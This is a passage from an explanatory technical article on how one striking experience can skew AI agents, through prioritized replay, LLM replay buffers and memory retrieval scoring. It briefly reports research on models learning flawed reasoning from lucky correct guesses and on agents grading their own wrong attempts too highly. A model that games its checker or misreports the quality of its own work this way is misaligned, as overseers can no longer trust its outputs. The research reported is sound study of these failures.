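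Liu and colleagues tested whether the problem was the content of the history or just its length by replacing 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation for five models in the Trust Game. Cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, from 2.2% to 87.9% for Llama-4-Scout and from 9.5% to 84.0% for Gemma-3-12B. GPT-OSS-20B recovered only to 36.3% and Mistral-7B to 45.4%. Most of the improvement disappeared when 40 of the 80 rounds were real.

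Prompt length therefore can't explain the collapse. But the experiment replaced dozens of defections at once with strong evidence of goodwill, so it doesn't measure how much a single remembered betrayal would matter in an otherwise cooperative record.

Both the benefit and the drawback of short histories fit Denrell and March's finding that less reliable recall reduces the bias. In a three-player game, Liu and colleagues gave one copy of GPT-OSS-20B a history of two past rounds and the other two copies a history of 80. Each player could keep a point or put it into a pool, which grew by half before the players shared it equally. The short-memory copy contributed 37.7% of the time and the others 5.0%. Each time it contributed, it lost half a point and each of the other players gained half a point.

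## How does prioritized replay magnify one surprising experience?

An agent with a replay buffer trains on each stored transition several times, so it can keep learning from old evidence about a route after it stops taking that route and gets no new evidence. *Prioritized experience replay* makes the agent train most often on the transitions whose outcomes it predicted worst, so a single crash or jackpot can take up a large share of its training. This can greatly speed up learning when outcomes are predictable. It causes problems when the outcome was due to luck, or when the agent's neural network applies what it learned to states where that outcome isn't evidence of what will happen.

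### Values, errors and bootstrapping

Agents of this kind estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward they can expect after taking action a in state s. Later rewards count for less. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is usually slightly below 1. After each transition, the agent compares its old estimate with one that takes account of what just happened. The gap between them is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error:

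δ = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The agent then changes Q(s, a) by a fraction of δ.

Suppose a robot estimates the value of entering a corridor at 5. It enters, receives no reward and reaches a door, where its best action has an estimated value of 8. If γ is 0.9, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for entering the corridor rises to 5.22.

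The robot corrected one estimate using another, without opening the door on this trip. This is called *bootstrapping*. It spreads the effect of a reward back, step by step, to the decisions that led there, but it spreads errors the same way. If the 8 came from one lucky find behind the door, that find also raises the value of the corridor and of whatever leads to it.

When a neural network estimates values, an update on one transition can also alter the values of states whose only connection to it is that the network represents them similarly, because the update changes weights that the network uses to compute those values too.

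### How the algorithm chooses what to replay

The Deep Q-Network (DQN), an agent that learned to play Atari games, draws stored transitions uniformly at random. It trains on a batch of 32 for every four new transitions, so it replays each one about eight times before the buffer discards it. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) proposed drawing transitions with large TD errors more often.

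1. The agent stores each new transition with the highest priority assigned so far. It does not yet have a TD error for the transition, and a high priority makes an early first replay likely.
2. It draws transition i with probability P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α, where pᵢ is the priority. Setting α to 0 gives uniform sampling, and higher values favour high priorities more strongly.
3. It recomputes the TD error with the current network and updates the priority. In the *proportional* variant, pᵢ = |δᵢ| + ε, where ε is a small constant that keeps every transition in play. In the *rank-based* variant, pᵢ = 1/rank(i), so the largest error has priority 1, the second largest ½, and so on.
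4. It multiplies each error by an *importance weight*, wᵢ = (1/(N × P(i)))^β, before adjusting the network. N is the number of stored transitions. The weights shrink the updates from transitions that the agent draws often, and dividing them all by the largest weight keeps any of them from exceeding 1.

Suppose a buffer holds 10,000 transitions, one with a TD error of 10 and the rest with errors of 0.1. At α = 1, the proportional variant draws the high-error transition 100 times as often as any other. At α = 0.6, the setting Schaul and colleagues chose, the ratio falls to 100^0.6 ≈ 16. The rank-based variant, with their setting of α = 0.7, draws the top-ranked transition about 2% of the time, regardless of the size of its error.

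The table shows how many replays this transition would get during its time in the buffer if its error stayed at 10 and the agent made eight draws for every transition it stored.

| Sampling rule | Share of draws | Replays |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.01% | 8 |
| Proportional, α = 0.6 | 0.16% | about 130 |
| Proportional, α = 1 | 0.99% | about 790 |
| Rank-based, α = 0.7 | 2.0% | about 1,600 |

Schaul and colleagues expected the rank-based variant to be more robust because it is insensitive to how extreme an outlier is. That protects against enormous errors, but here rank-based sampling gives the outlier over twelve times the share that proportional sampling at α = 0.6 gives it. The proportional share would match the rank-based share only if the error reached about 700.

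Importance weights offset part of the extra sampling. At β = 0.4, the large-error transition has a weight of about 0.33 when the others have a weight of 1, which cuts the factor of 16 to about 5. Schaul and colleagues raise β gradually to 1 during training, and at 1 the weights cancel the extra sampling entirely. Updates are also proportional to δ, so even without extra sampling, an error of 10 moves the estimate 100 times as far as an error of 0.1. At β = 0.4, the two effects together give this transition about 500 times the influence of any other.

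As a further safeguard, the Atari agents clipped rewards and TD errors to between −1 and 1. The error of 10 would then count as 1, and at α = 0.6 the agent would draw that experience only four times as often as the rest. However, clipping also prevents the agent from distinguishing a loss of 100 from a loss of 1.

In a predictable environment, the extra replay of a surprising transition also stops by itself. If the agent keeps its values in a lookup table and has a learning rate of 0.1, each replay removes a tenth of the remaining error. After 44 replays the error has fallen from 10 to 0.1, and the agent replays that transition no more often than the others.

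### A single success that deserves the attention

Schaul and colleagues tested prioritized replay on a task in which one episode contains nearly all the information. In Blind Cliffwalk, the agent must choose the correct one of two actions in each of n consecutive states. A wrong action ends the episode with no reward, and completing the sequence earns 1. They filled the buffer by playing every possible sequence once, so exactly one transition had a reward. With 16 states, the buffer contained 131,070 transitions. With prioritized replay, the agent learned the correct values in far fewer updates than with uniform replay, in some cases several orders of magnitude fewer.

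Few replay experiments isolate a single striking episode as cleanly as this one, but its task gives the agent almost no opportunity to overgeneralize. Outcomes are deterministic, so one success is enough to establish the reward for that sequence of actions. The right action also alternates from state to state, so the agent can't learn a general preference for one action. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of replaying an informative episode, not the danger of applying it too widely.

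On Atari, prioritization raised DQN's median score across 49 games from 48% to 106% of the human level, where 0% is random play. The proportional variant raised the median score of Double DQN, a stronger baseline, from 111% to 128% across 57 games. These scores measure the combined effect of reweighting up to a million stored transitions. In a comparison on a few games, using full importance weights from the start slowed early learning compared with using no weights, but reduced the risk of settling too early on a poor strategy.

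### Surprises that never fade

Replay does not shrink an error that comes from chance. Suppose an agent has tried a risky action 100 times, receiving 100 points once and nothing the other 99 times. Even if the agent has learned the average reward of 1 point exactly, the record of the jackpot has a TD error of 99, and each of the other records has an error of −1. The jackpot therefore keeps its high priority however often the agent replays it.

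Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, showed how prioritized replay changes the value the agent learns. An agent that minimizes squared error, ½δ², adjusts its estimate in proportion to the derivative, δ. If it also samples transitions in proportion to |δ|, each one's expected contribution is proportional to |δ| × δ. That is the derivative of ⅓|δ|³, so on average the agent behaves as if it sampled uniformly and minimized the cube of the absolute error.

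In general, sampling contributes a factor of |δ|^α and the importance weights contribute |δ|^(−αβ), so the agent effectively minimizes |δ|^(2 + α − αβ). With full weighting (β = 1), the exponent returns to 2 for any α. This result assumes that priorities match the current errors, but a real buffer updates a priority only when the agent replays the transition.

Minimizing squared error gives the mean, while minimizing a higher power of the error pulls the estimate toward extreme outcomes. For the risky action, the learned value v minimizes (100 − v)^p + 99 × v^p, where p is the power.

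| Setting | Power p | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling, or any α with β = 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 2.36 | 3.3 |
| α = 0.6, β = 0 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 3 | 9.1 |

If a safe action always gives a reward of 2, an agent with any of the last three settings would prefer the risky action because of a single lucky result. Similarly, if an action loses 100 once in 100 tries, an agent with α = 0.6 and β = 0.4 would value it at −3.3 instead of −1.

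Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, tested almost exactly this choice. The safe action gave a reward of 2, and the risky one gave 100 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise. Averaged over training, agents with uniform replay chose the safe action in 98% of evaluations, and agents with prioritized replay chose it in 61%. By the end, every agent had learned to choose the safe action. The calculation above predicts this recovery, because the agents' β rose from 0.4 toward 1, and the risky action's value falls below 2 once β passes about 0.7.

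Unlike an agent subject to the hot stove effect, a replay agent still has the records of the 99 ordinary outcomes. It can therefore correct its estimate of the action's value by weighting those records properly, without trying the action again.

Rare, large penalties can similarly hurt an agent that uses prioritized replay. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof also used FrozenLake, a grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. They set the reward at 100 for the goal and −300 for a hole, and each move went in the intended direction 99% of the time. Late in training, agents reached the goal in 62% of evaluations with prioritized replay and 86% with uniform replay. Some of these gaps narrowed when they tuned the replay settings. Both experiments vary how the agent replays rare outcomes, but an agent could meet the same outcome many times, so neither measures the effect of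 one occurrence.

### Separating information from luck

Changing what the agent minimizes can remove the bias. Fujimoto and colleagues use absolute error instead of squared error for large errors, and sample small errors uniformly. The effective loss for large errors then grows as the error raised to the power 1 + α, which never exceeds 2. On Humanoid, a simulated walking task, standard prioritized replay lowered an existing algorithm's score from 6,437 to 5,629, while the corrected version raised it to 7,856. On Atari, the corrected version beat standard prioritized replay in nine of ten games.

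Fujimoto and colleagues also tried uniform sampling with a loss function that produces the same average updates as the corrected sampling. It worked equally well on the simulated control tasks, including Humanoid, so the improvement there came from the loss, not from replaying selected transitions more often. On Atari, uniform sampling with this loss did worse than standard prioritized replay in six of ten games.

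The correction can go too far. With α at 0.6, it would value the risky action at about 0.16, well below its true average of 1. An agent would then react less to a lucky success, but it would also underweight a single disaster by the same margin.

In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) instead remove the effect of chance by training a second estimator to predict the average TD error for each state and action, then using the size of that prediction as the priority. In the jackpot example, once the agent has learned the right value, one error of 99 and 99 errors of −1 average to zero, so the jackpot no longer gets extra priority.

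*Uncertainty prioritized replay* separates what the agent could still learn from what will always be random. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, set the priority to

p = ½ log(1 + E/A).

E measures the uncertainty that more data could remove. It combines the disagreement among several value estimators with the squared distance between their average and the value suggested by the transition. A measures the randomness that would remain, estimated as the spread of possible returns. When E is 1, the priority is 0.35 if A is 1 but 0.005 if A is 100. The agent therefore replays transitions more often when it can learn more from them.

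Carrasco-Davis and colleagues first compared the two priorities on five options that had the same average reward of 2 but different amounts of normally distributed noise. Prioritizing by TD error favoured the noisiest options, while the new priority replayed the steadier ones more often and led to more accurate estimates. In a gridworld with random rewards near the start and a large, guaranteed reward at the end, TD error again concentrated replay on the noisy squares.

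An agent with ten estimators then played 57 Atari games. Its median score was above the baselines' throughout training. One baseline had the same ten estimators but used TD error as the priority, so the extra estimators alone don't explain the gain. The improvement was large in games such as Asterix and Chopper Command, but the agent did worse in a few others, including Breakout. Each result averages only three training runs.

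This priority may still fail on a lone jackpot. Suppose the estimators agree and have learned the risky action's payoffs exactly, so that A equals the variance of the payoffs, 99. E is then 99² for the record of the jackpot and 1 for a record of a zero payoff. The priorities are about 2.3 and 0.005, a ratio of more than 400, compared with 99 for TD error. Dividing by A keeps noisy actions from crowding out steady ones, but an action's luckiest record can still crowd out its other records.

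Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof point out that prioritized replay chooses both which state and action to practise and which recorded outcome to practise with. The agent may have good reason to return to a surprising situation, but not to treat its most surprising outcome as typical. Their method, SAMPLE, uses priorities only to choose the state and action, then picks uniformly among the outcomes recorded for that pair. In the jackpot example, standard prioritized replay at α = 0.6 would draw the jackpot in about 14% of the replays of the risky action, while SAMPLE would draw it in 1%.

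With SAMPLE, agents chose the safe action in 98% of evaluations over training, the same as with uniform replay. In FrozenLake, success late in training rose from 62% to 87%. However, SAMPLE needs several records of the same state and action, which agents rarely have when their input is an image. For five simplified Atari games, Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof grouped similar images with a separately trained network. They gave each positive reward a 2% chance of being 30 points lower and otherwise raised it slightly, keeping the average unchanged. SAMPLE reduced the harm from these rare losses in four of the five games.

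When only one record of a situation exists, SAMPLE has no other record to offset it. An agent that crashed on its only trip down a road will therefore replay that crash whenever it draws a record of that road.

### How the effect spreads to other states

The jackpot example concerns a single value, so it shows an agent giving one outcome too much weight but not yet applying it to other situations. Panahi and colleagues studied how an agent can come to do that. Their agent started at the left end of a chain of 50 states and moved at random, earning a reward of 1 for reaching the right end and nothing elsewhere. It only had to learn the value of each state, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

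The correct values fall steeply with distance from the reward, from about 0.88 one step from the end to 0.24 ten steps away and 0.03 halfway along the chain. The correct generalization gradient is therefore known, because these values show how much a reward at the end should raise the value of every other state.

With a lookup table, prioritized replay learned the values faster than uniform replay. At first it mostly replayed the rewarded transition, then earlier transitions in the chain as the reward information propagated back to them. With a small neural network, the simplest form of prioritization increased the error in the value estimates early in training, before it fell again.

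A reward at one end of the chain raised the values of distant states far more than it should have, which is overgeneralization in the strict sense. Panahi and colleagues suggest that three things combined to cause this. The agent replayed the rewarded transition too often, which pushed up the network's estimate at the end of the chain. Because the network generalizes, its estimates for other states rose too. Bootstrapping then used those inflated estimates to update the estimates for the states before them, which created new errors and more replay.

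They tested the role of bootstrapping with a *target network*, an older copy of the network used to estimate the next state's value. Inflated estimates can't feed back immediately while the copy stays fixed. Refreshing it every 100 or 500 updates, instead of after every one, reduced the early rise in error, and at 500 the pattern of values closely resembled the lookup table's. This supports the explanation, although the test changed only one of the three causes. Refreshing the copy less often also slows the useful spread of information, so the agent ended up only slightly better than with uniform replay.

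The early rise did not appear with priorities based on expected error, or with the full algorithm of Schaul and colleagues, which uses importance weights and mixes in some uniform sampling. For neural networks, preventing the same transition from appearing twice in a batch did not solve the problem, and neither did refreshing the priorities of the whole buffer every ten steps.

Prioritization gave no reliable advantage once agents chose their own actions. In a version of the chain where the goal was to reach the right end quickly, no basic prioritized method beat uniform replay when agents used a lookup table, and the results with neural networks overlapped too much to rank the methods. Prioritization also didn't improve learning on three standard control problems or on Cliffworld, a grid where falling off a cliff brings a large penalty. Panahi and colleagues ran each method 100 times on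 these four tasks, so they would probably have detected a large benefit.

In Cliffworld, some agents with uniform replay and some with ordinary prioritized replay did badly for short periods even late in training, which average scores don't show. Agents that used expected error had fewer of these collapses. The reason is uncertain because Panahi and colleagues did not trace the collapses to particular falls. The chain experiment comes closer to isolating a cause because only one kind of transition has a reward, but the random walk can reach the end many times and fill the buffer with copies of that transition.

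### Replay in language-model training

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The model writes several attempts at a task, an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Most methods use each attempt for one update and then discard it. Generating attempts takes a lot of computation, so several research groups have added replay buffers. These buffers usually store whole attempts instead of single transitions, and the model uses them only in training.

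In these systems, an experience's priority often does not shrink as the model learns from it, the way a TD error does. In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ma, Zeng and colleagues set the priority of an attempt to the size of its reward, which stays fixed. On a task that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, such a rule replays almost only successes, and an early success keeps its priority indefinitely.

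Meanwhile, the model changes, and an old attempt may become one it would almost never write now. Correcting for this gives a few attempts very large weights and most attempts weights near zero. Ma and colleagues show that n stored attempts are worth at most n × exp(−D) fresh ones, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the current model has moved from the one that wrote them. At D = 1, 100 stored attempts are worth no more than 37 fresh ones, and at D = 3, no more than 5.

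One remedy multiplies the priority by exp(−age/τ), where age is measured in training steps. With the default τ = 500, it takes about 550 steps for the priority of an attempt with a reward of 3 to fall to that of a new attempt with a reward of 1.

On a task that involved searching for answers to questions, the best success rates were 50.8% when training without replay, 33.6% with ordinary prioritized replay and 74.2% with the age discount. On an easy version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle scored from −1 to 3, the best scores were 0.49, −0.91 and 2.30, in the same order. Ordinary prioritized replay did worse than no replay on all seven main tasks, though sometimes only slightly, and the age discount did best on all seven.

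The comparison shows that the age discount matters a great deal, but not that favouring large rewards caused the harm. It has no condition that draws old attempts uniformly, which might have done just as badly. Slower discounting also failed in Sokoban, where τ = 1,500 gave a score of −0.90. With as many as 50,000 attempts in the buffer, we can't tell from the results what effect any one of them had.

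Other methods give more weight to attempts that were unusual for their question. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model answer a question several times and compares each score with the group's average. The difference, divided by the group's standard deviation, is the answer's *advantage*. If one answer in eight is correct, it has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. If seven are correct, the one wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65.

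In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) use the size of each attempt's advantage as its priority, with α = 0.5. A lone success or failure in a group of eight attempts is then drawn 2.65 times as often as each of the others. They deliberately omit the importance weights that would cancel this preference. To limit the damage from outdated attempts, they drop any more than ten training steps old and add replayed attempts to each batch without displacing new ones.

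Across five mathematics benchmarks, the method modestly improved average accuracy over GRPO without replay, by 0.61, 0.60 and 1.66 percentage points for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation across the three training runs was 2.25 points, larger than the gain itself. A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed no improvement.

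Yoo and colleagues compared prioritized replay with uniform replay. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 15.75% without replay, 16.19% with uniformly drawn attempts and 16.58% with priority for large advantages. The safeguards mattered more than the priority did. When attempts could be up to 60 steps old, accuracy fell to 15.28%. When the 4-billion-parameter model drew new and old attempts from one common pool, it scored 23.54%, compared with 26.71% without replay. Each figure comes from one training run, and the comparisons are between rules for whole buffers, so they don't measure the effect of any one unusual answer.

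A rare success may also be correct for the wrong reason, because a checker that examines only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound solution. *ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a "snowball effect" in which a model repeatedly trains on its lucky guesses and adopts their faulty reasoning. In the paper's example, a model began to insert useless blocks of code into its answers to mathematics problems, a habit traced to stored answers that the model had written with high uncertainty. This is one of the clearest cases of a replayed success spreading to tasks where it doesn't apply, but the paper did not test whether removing one particular answer would have prevented it.

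Zhan and colleagues' method, ExGRPO, stores only correct answers and favours questions that the model gets right about half the time. For each question, it replays the stored answer that the current model is least uncertain about, which is nearly the opposite of favouring surprise. They chose this rule after using another language model to judge the reasoning behind correct answers and finding that sound reasoning tended to come with lower uncertainty.

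ExGRPO raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks from 45.3 to 48.3 when half of each batch came from the replay buffer. When replay made up 75% of the batch, performance fell below that of training without replay, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to too little exploration. The result concerns the amount of replay, not the salience of the stored answers, but it shows that even carefully selected successes can do harm when they replace too much new experience.

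Lucky hits also helped a weaker model, Llama-3.1 8B, which solved so few training problems that ordinary training gave it little to learn from and eventually collapsed. Replaying its few early successes kept training stable and led to higher rewards. Zhan and colleagues normally wait until a model solves more than 35% of a batch before they turn on replay, so that the buffer doesn't fill with poor reasoning, but they dropped that condition for Llama because of the collapse.

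## Why does a text-memory agent keep retrieving and copying the same episode?

Storing an episode as text doesn't change the model's weights, so even a striking episode can affect a new task only if the agent puts its record into the model's context. The episode's influence depends on how often the agent retrieves the record and how closely the model follows it.

### From a finished task to the next prompt

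*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian et al., 2026), a survey of agent memory, describes the simplest store as a set of trajectories, each listing the observations and actions of one task in order. A typical agent uses such a store in four steps.

1. After a task, it saves the record as text, often with a time stamp or a score.
2. An *embedding model* converts the record, or just the description of its task, into a long list of numbers. Texts about similar subjects get similar lists.
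3. When a new task arrives, the agent embeds its description too and compares it with every stored list. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles.
4. The agent copies the highest-scoring records into the prompt, and the model responds with them in view.

None of these steps checks whether the old case and the new one have the same cause. A record of jade failing to fuse with opal would probably score as very similar to a question about fusing jade with some other gem, although the failure is weak evidence about the new pair.

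A small difference in score can also determine whether a record appears in the prompt. If the agent retrieves four records, the prompt includes the fourth-ranked one in full and omits the fifth, even if their scores are nearly equal.

### How a striking event can outrank a relevant one

Many agents don't rank memories by similarity alone. The best-known scoring rule comes from Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, who used ChatGPT to run 25 characters in a simulated town. Each character retrieves the memories with the highest

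score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance.

Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the character last retrieved the memory. For importance, the language model rates how poignant the event is from 1 to 10 when it creates the memory. The prompt includes brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up or college acceptance as examples of a 10. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation. The system rescales each score to between 0 and 1 and gives all three a weight of 1.

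Suppose a character is deciding what to cook for a friend. One memory is of a painful break-up a week ago, with an importance of 10 and a relevance of 0.2. Another is of yesterday's shopping trip, with an importance of 2 and a relevance of 0.6. The character hasn't retrieved either memory since it was formed.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up, a week old | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.63 |
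| Shopping trip, a day old | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 1.60 |

The break-up ranks higher, although it is older and much less relevant. The margin is narrow. The shopping trip would rank higher if the weight on importance fell below 0.96, the weight on relevance rose above 1.08, or the weight on recency rose above 1.07.

The ranking also depends on what else is in the store, because rescaling sets the highest value on each measure to 1 and the lowest to 0. The table assumes that other memories cover the full range on each measure. If the break-up were the oldest memory, its recency would be 0 and the shopping trip's would be 0.80. The break-up would then score 1.20 and the shopping trip 1.51, so the shopping trip would rank first. Similarly, in a store where no event is rated above 3 for importance, an event rated 3 gets a rescaled importance of 1.

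Retrieving a memory raises its later scores, because recency counts from the last retrieval rather than the event. Once the character retrieves the break-up, its recency returns to 1. A day later, it would score 2.09 for a task where its relevance is again 0.2. A memory with an importance of 2 that the character last retrieved at the same time would score lower, even with a relevance of 1. Frequent retrieval can therefore keep a striking memory near the top of the ranking long after the event.

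The importance rating is a poor guide to a memory's value as evidence. The model assigns it before the later task is known, and is prompted to rate the event's emotional weight rather than what can be learned from it. For example, a break-up may well deserve a 10 for its importance in someone's life, even though it is no evidence about what to cook.

This matters less for Park and colleagues because they wanted characters to behave believably, and a person might well dwell on a break-up while planning dinner. Their experiments compared characters with limited access to memory, reflection or planning, which doesn't isolate the effect of the importance rating.

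Most retrieval-based memory systems still use the rule, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) also has a language model estimate each memory's importance, for characters that have to organize and attend social events. There is less reason to want a human tendency to dwell on the past in an agent that queries databases or makes payments.

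### Ranking by salience among relevant memories

When importance and relevance scores are added together, high importance can make up for low relevance. *PsychoAgent* prevents this by applying them in sequence. It stores each significant event twice, as a factual record and as an emotional interpretation with a salience between 0 and 1. In a new situation, it retrieves the ten factual records closest in meaning. It also shortlists the 30 emotional memories closest in meaning and keeps the ten with the highest salience. An intense memory that is far from the current subject should not reach the shortlist.

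The evaluation used three invented conflicts, each with 15 factual and 36 emotional memories. In one, a character named Sara finds an overdue electricity bill, and her partner Bob says it isn't a big deal. Her most salient memory, with a score of 0.98, is of a childhood power cut during which adults argued about money. Before the evaluation, the experimenters marked ten emotional memories for each conflict as critical.

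The full system retrieved an average of 9.3 of the ten critical memories, compared with 5.0 for a version that ranked emotional memories by similarity alone. The average similarity of everything retrieved fell only slightly, from 0.729 to 0.718.

This was an easy test for the full system. A shortlist of 30 from a store of 36 excludes only six memories, so the result is weak evidence of how well the gate would work in a store of thousands. In Sara's case, the ten critical memories are also the ten most salient, so ranking by salience alone would have found all of them. The test shows that the system retrieves salient memories, but it doesn't show that salient memories are the ones the system needs.

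Sara's store also contains a memory of feeling safe when Bob calmly handled an emergency repair. This memory is evidence about Bob's reliability, but its salience is 0.69, too low for the top ten. If the agent drew only on the emotional memories it retrieved, it would judge Bob without this one.

The change in retrieval also had little measurable effect on behaviour. Five people rated 27 responses without knowing which version had produced them. The full system averaged 4.76 out of 5 and the version without salience ranking averaged 4.62, a difference that was not statistically significant. *PsychoAgent* suggests that every version could respond sensibly because each prompt already described the conflict. The paper predicts that salience would do harm when the agent retrieves intense but irrelevant memories, and it recommends limiting repeated retrieval, but the experiment didn't test this.

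### Agents follow the examples they retrieve

In other settings, retrieved records strongly affect what agents do. Xiong and colleagues use the term *experience-following* for agents' tendency to repeat the record of a similar task.

Besides the hospital-records and driving agents, they studied one that retrieves three cases and classifies network traffic from internet-connected devices by type of attack. For the hospital agent, which answers questions by writing code, they measured task similarity by comparing embeddings and output similarity with a tool for detecting plagiarized code. For the driving agent, they compared the planned path with the path in the record.

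Similar questions often have similar correct answers, so even an agent without memory would show some correlation between the two kinds of similarity. The correlation alone therefore doesn't prove that agents copy. Experiments that changed the records are better evidence.

In one experiment, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same cases as before but replaced its own stored paths with the correct ones. The agent immediately did better. Its lead over the original version grew as it completed more tasks if the original stored every attempt or used a lenient filter. In another experiment, they added random noise to the paths in the agent's initial memory and stored nothing new. Performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks. The model and the tasks were the same, so the errors in the records must have caused the drop.

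Which attempts the agent stores therefore matters a great deal. The lenient filter relied on a language model's judgement, which for the hospital agent was just the model's own signal that it had finished the task. The strict filter compared each attempt with the known answer or, for driving, with the correct path.

| Agent | Success with lenient filter | Success with strict filter |
|---|---|---|
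| Hospital records | 31.4% | 38.9% |
| Driving | 37.0% | 50.9% |
| Network attacks | 60.7% | 63.3% |

For the hospital agent, even the lenient filter worked much better than storing everything or keeping only the initial examples. The driving agent ended with almost the same number of records under both filters, 1,161 and 1,178, so the 14-point difference can't come from having more examples.

A lenient filter can admit many errors into an agent's memory. The hospital agent's store began with 100 records and grew to 1,012 under the strict filter. If those 912 additions were the 38.9% of answers that were correct, the agent attempted about 2,350 questions. With the lenient filter, it answered about 735 of them correctly but stored 1,781 attempts, so at least 1,046 of the stored attempts, nearly three in five, must have been wrong.

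These experiments measure the effect of memory errors in general. The agents retrieved cases by similarity, and nobody varied how striking a case was. The results still show that the cases a scoring rule selects can strongly affect what such an agent does next.

Even a record that seems correct can help little, or mislead the agent, when retrieved. Xiong and colleagues use the term *misaligned experience replay* for such records, which they identified while testing rules that delete memories with poor results. The deleted and retained records came from tasks about equally similar to the new ones, but the agent's output resembled the deleted records much less.

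That pattern is weak evidence of overgeneralization, because if the agent had wrongly applied an old solution to a new task, its output should have closely resembled the old one. The low resemblance suggests that the agent found little to use in these records and had to work out the task itself. Some of the records may also have been less sound than they seemed, because the strict filter for hospital questions only checked whether the output contained the right answer.

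Luo and colleagues describe a danger closer to overgeneralization: agents have a strong tendency to follow past successes, and even a corrected record can cause errors when the context changes slightly.

The tendency to copy retrieved episodes also makes a text store useful. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) had agents collect their own successful attempts and use them as examples. Simply accumulating successes improved performance substantially on three benchmarks. But the researchers also observed that a single early attempt can steer many later ones toward a particular strategy.

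### How one attempt becomes many records

Du warns that one bad entry can pollute a memory store for many steps. To see when this is likely, suppose an agent has four records of similar tasks, one of which contains a mistake. For each new task of this kind, the agent retrieves one record at random, copies its method and stores the result, whether right or wrong.

The mistake and the correct methods all soon have many copies, and on average the mistake's share of the store stays at one quarter. Its share in any one store depends on which records the agent happens to retrieve first. In one store out of eight, the mistake eventually makes up more than half of the records. This process is called a *Pólya urn*.

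Now suppose the mistake was striking, so the agent is twice as likely to retrieve the mistaken record, or any given copy of it, as any given correct record. The share of mistaken records in the store then tends toward 100%. Ignoring chance variation, there are nine mistaken and nine correct records after 14 tasks, and 100 mistaken and 30 correct after 126. A modest preference for a striking episode is therefore enough for its copies to fill most of the store, provided the agent prefers the copies too.

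With a strict filter, the mistake's share of memory shrinks toward zero instead, even if the agent prefers it two to one. The agent still fails whenever it retrieves the mistaken record, but it doesn't store the failure, while each success adds a correct record. This fits what Xiong and colleagues found for the driving agent. With the strict filter, it started out behind the version with corrected records but overtook it after about 2,000 tasks.

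Copies can also make one piece of evidence look like several. In the simplified fusion game, one failure raised the probability that all fusions of a certain kind fail from 0.1 to 0.18. Suppose the agent then retrieves that failure, tries the same pair three more times and stores each result. Outcomes are deterministic, so the repeats add no information about other pairs. But if the agent retrieves all four records and treats them as independent failures, it would raise the probability to 0.64.

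When agents have no known answers to check against, they often have to grade their own attempts, and those grades can favour mistakes too. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that store each attempt with its grade. Wrong attempts tended to get higher grades than they deserved. In the paper's analysis, a record's influence is the probability that the agent retrieves it multiplied by how much the agent trusts it, and an inflated grade can raise either.

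Suppose a store has 10 wrong records and 90 correct ones, and the agent retrieves each with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the record's grade. If correct records are graded 1 and wrong ones 0, the agent retrieves a wrong record 3.9% of the time. If the agent grades every record 1, this rises to 10%.

Ranking by similarity alone would remove this effect, but not the grade's effect on trust. Assuming that the model trusts records with higher grades more, Asadolahi and colleagues prove that an inflated grade still gives a wrong record more influence if the prompt shows each record's grade.

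BIRD is a benchmark where an agent translates questions into database queries. An agent whose memory contained inflated self-assigned grades answered 54.0% correctly, slightly more than the 52.4% it answered without memory. When the agent lowered the grades of records that a separate signal marked as overrated, accuracy rose to 56.9%. The experiment tested unreliable grades across a whole store, so it doesn't show the effect of one especially overrated attempt.

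Some designs try to stop a few records from dominating. Sarukkai and colleagues kept several separate databases of successful attempts. After 10 tasks, and again each time the number of tasks doubled, they replaced the database with the worst recent performance with a copy of the best. A misleading early success can then be confined to one database, although copying a database that did well by chance can spread the habits an agent picks up from it.

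*MEMOIR* (2026) changes the scoring instead. After each answer, it works out which retrieved memories deserve credit and updates their importance, so importance depends on how a memory has been used and not only on how striking it seemed at first. A diversity penalty makes the agent less likely to fill its prompt with near-copies of one record. The score also includes a bonus for rarely retrieved memories, based on the UCB algorithm. This lets the agent test whether neglected records are useful, but it will sometimes fill one of the few places in its prompt with a record that doesn't help.

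## How does one case become a general rule in memory?

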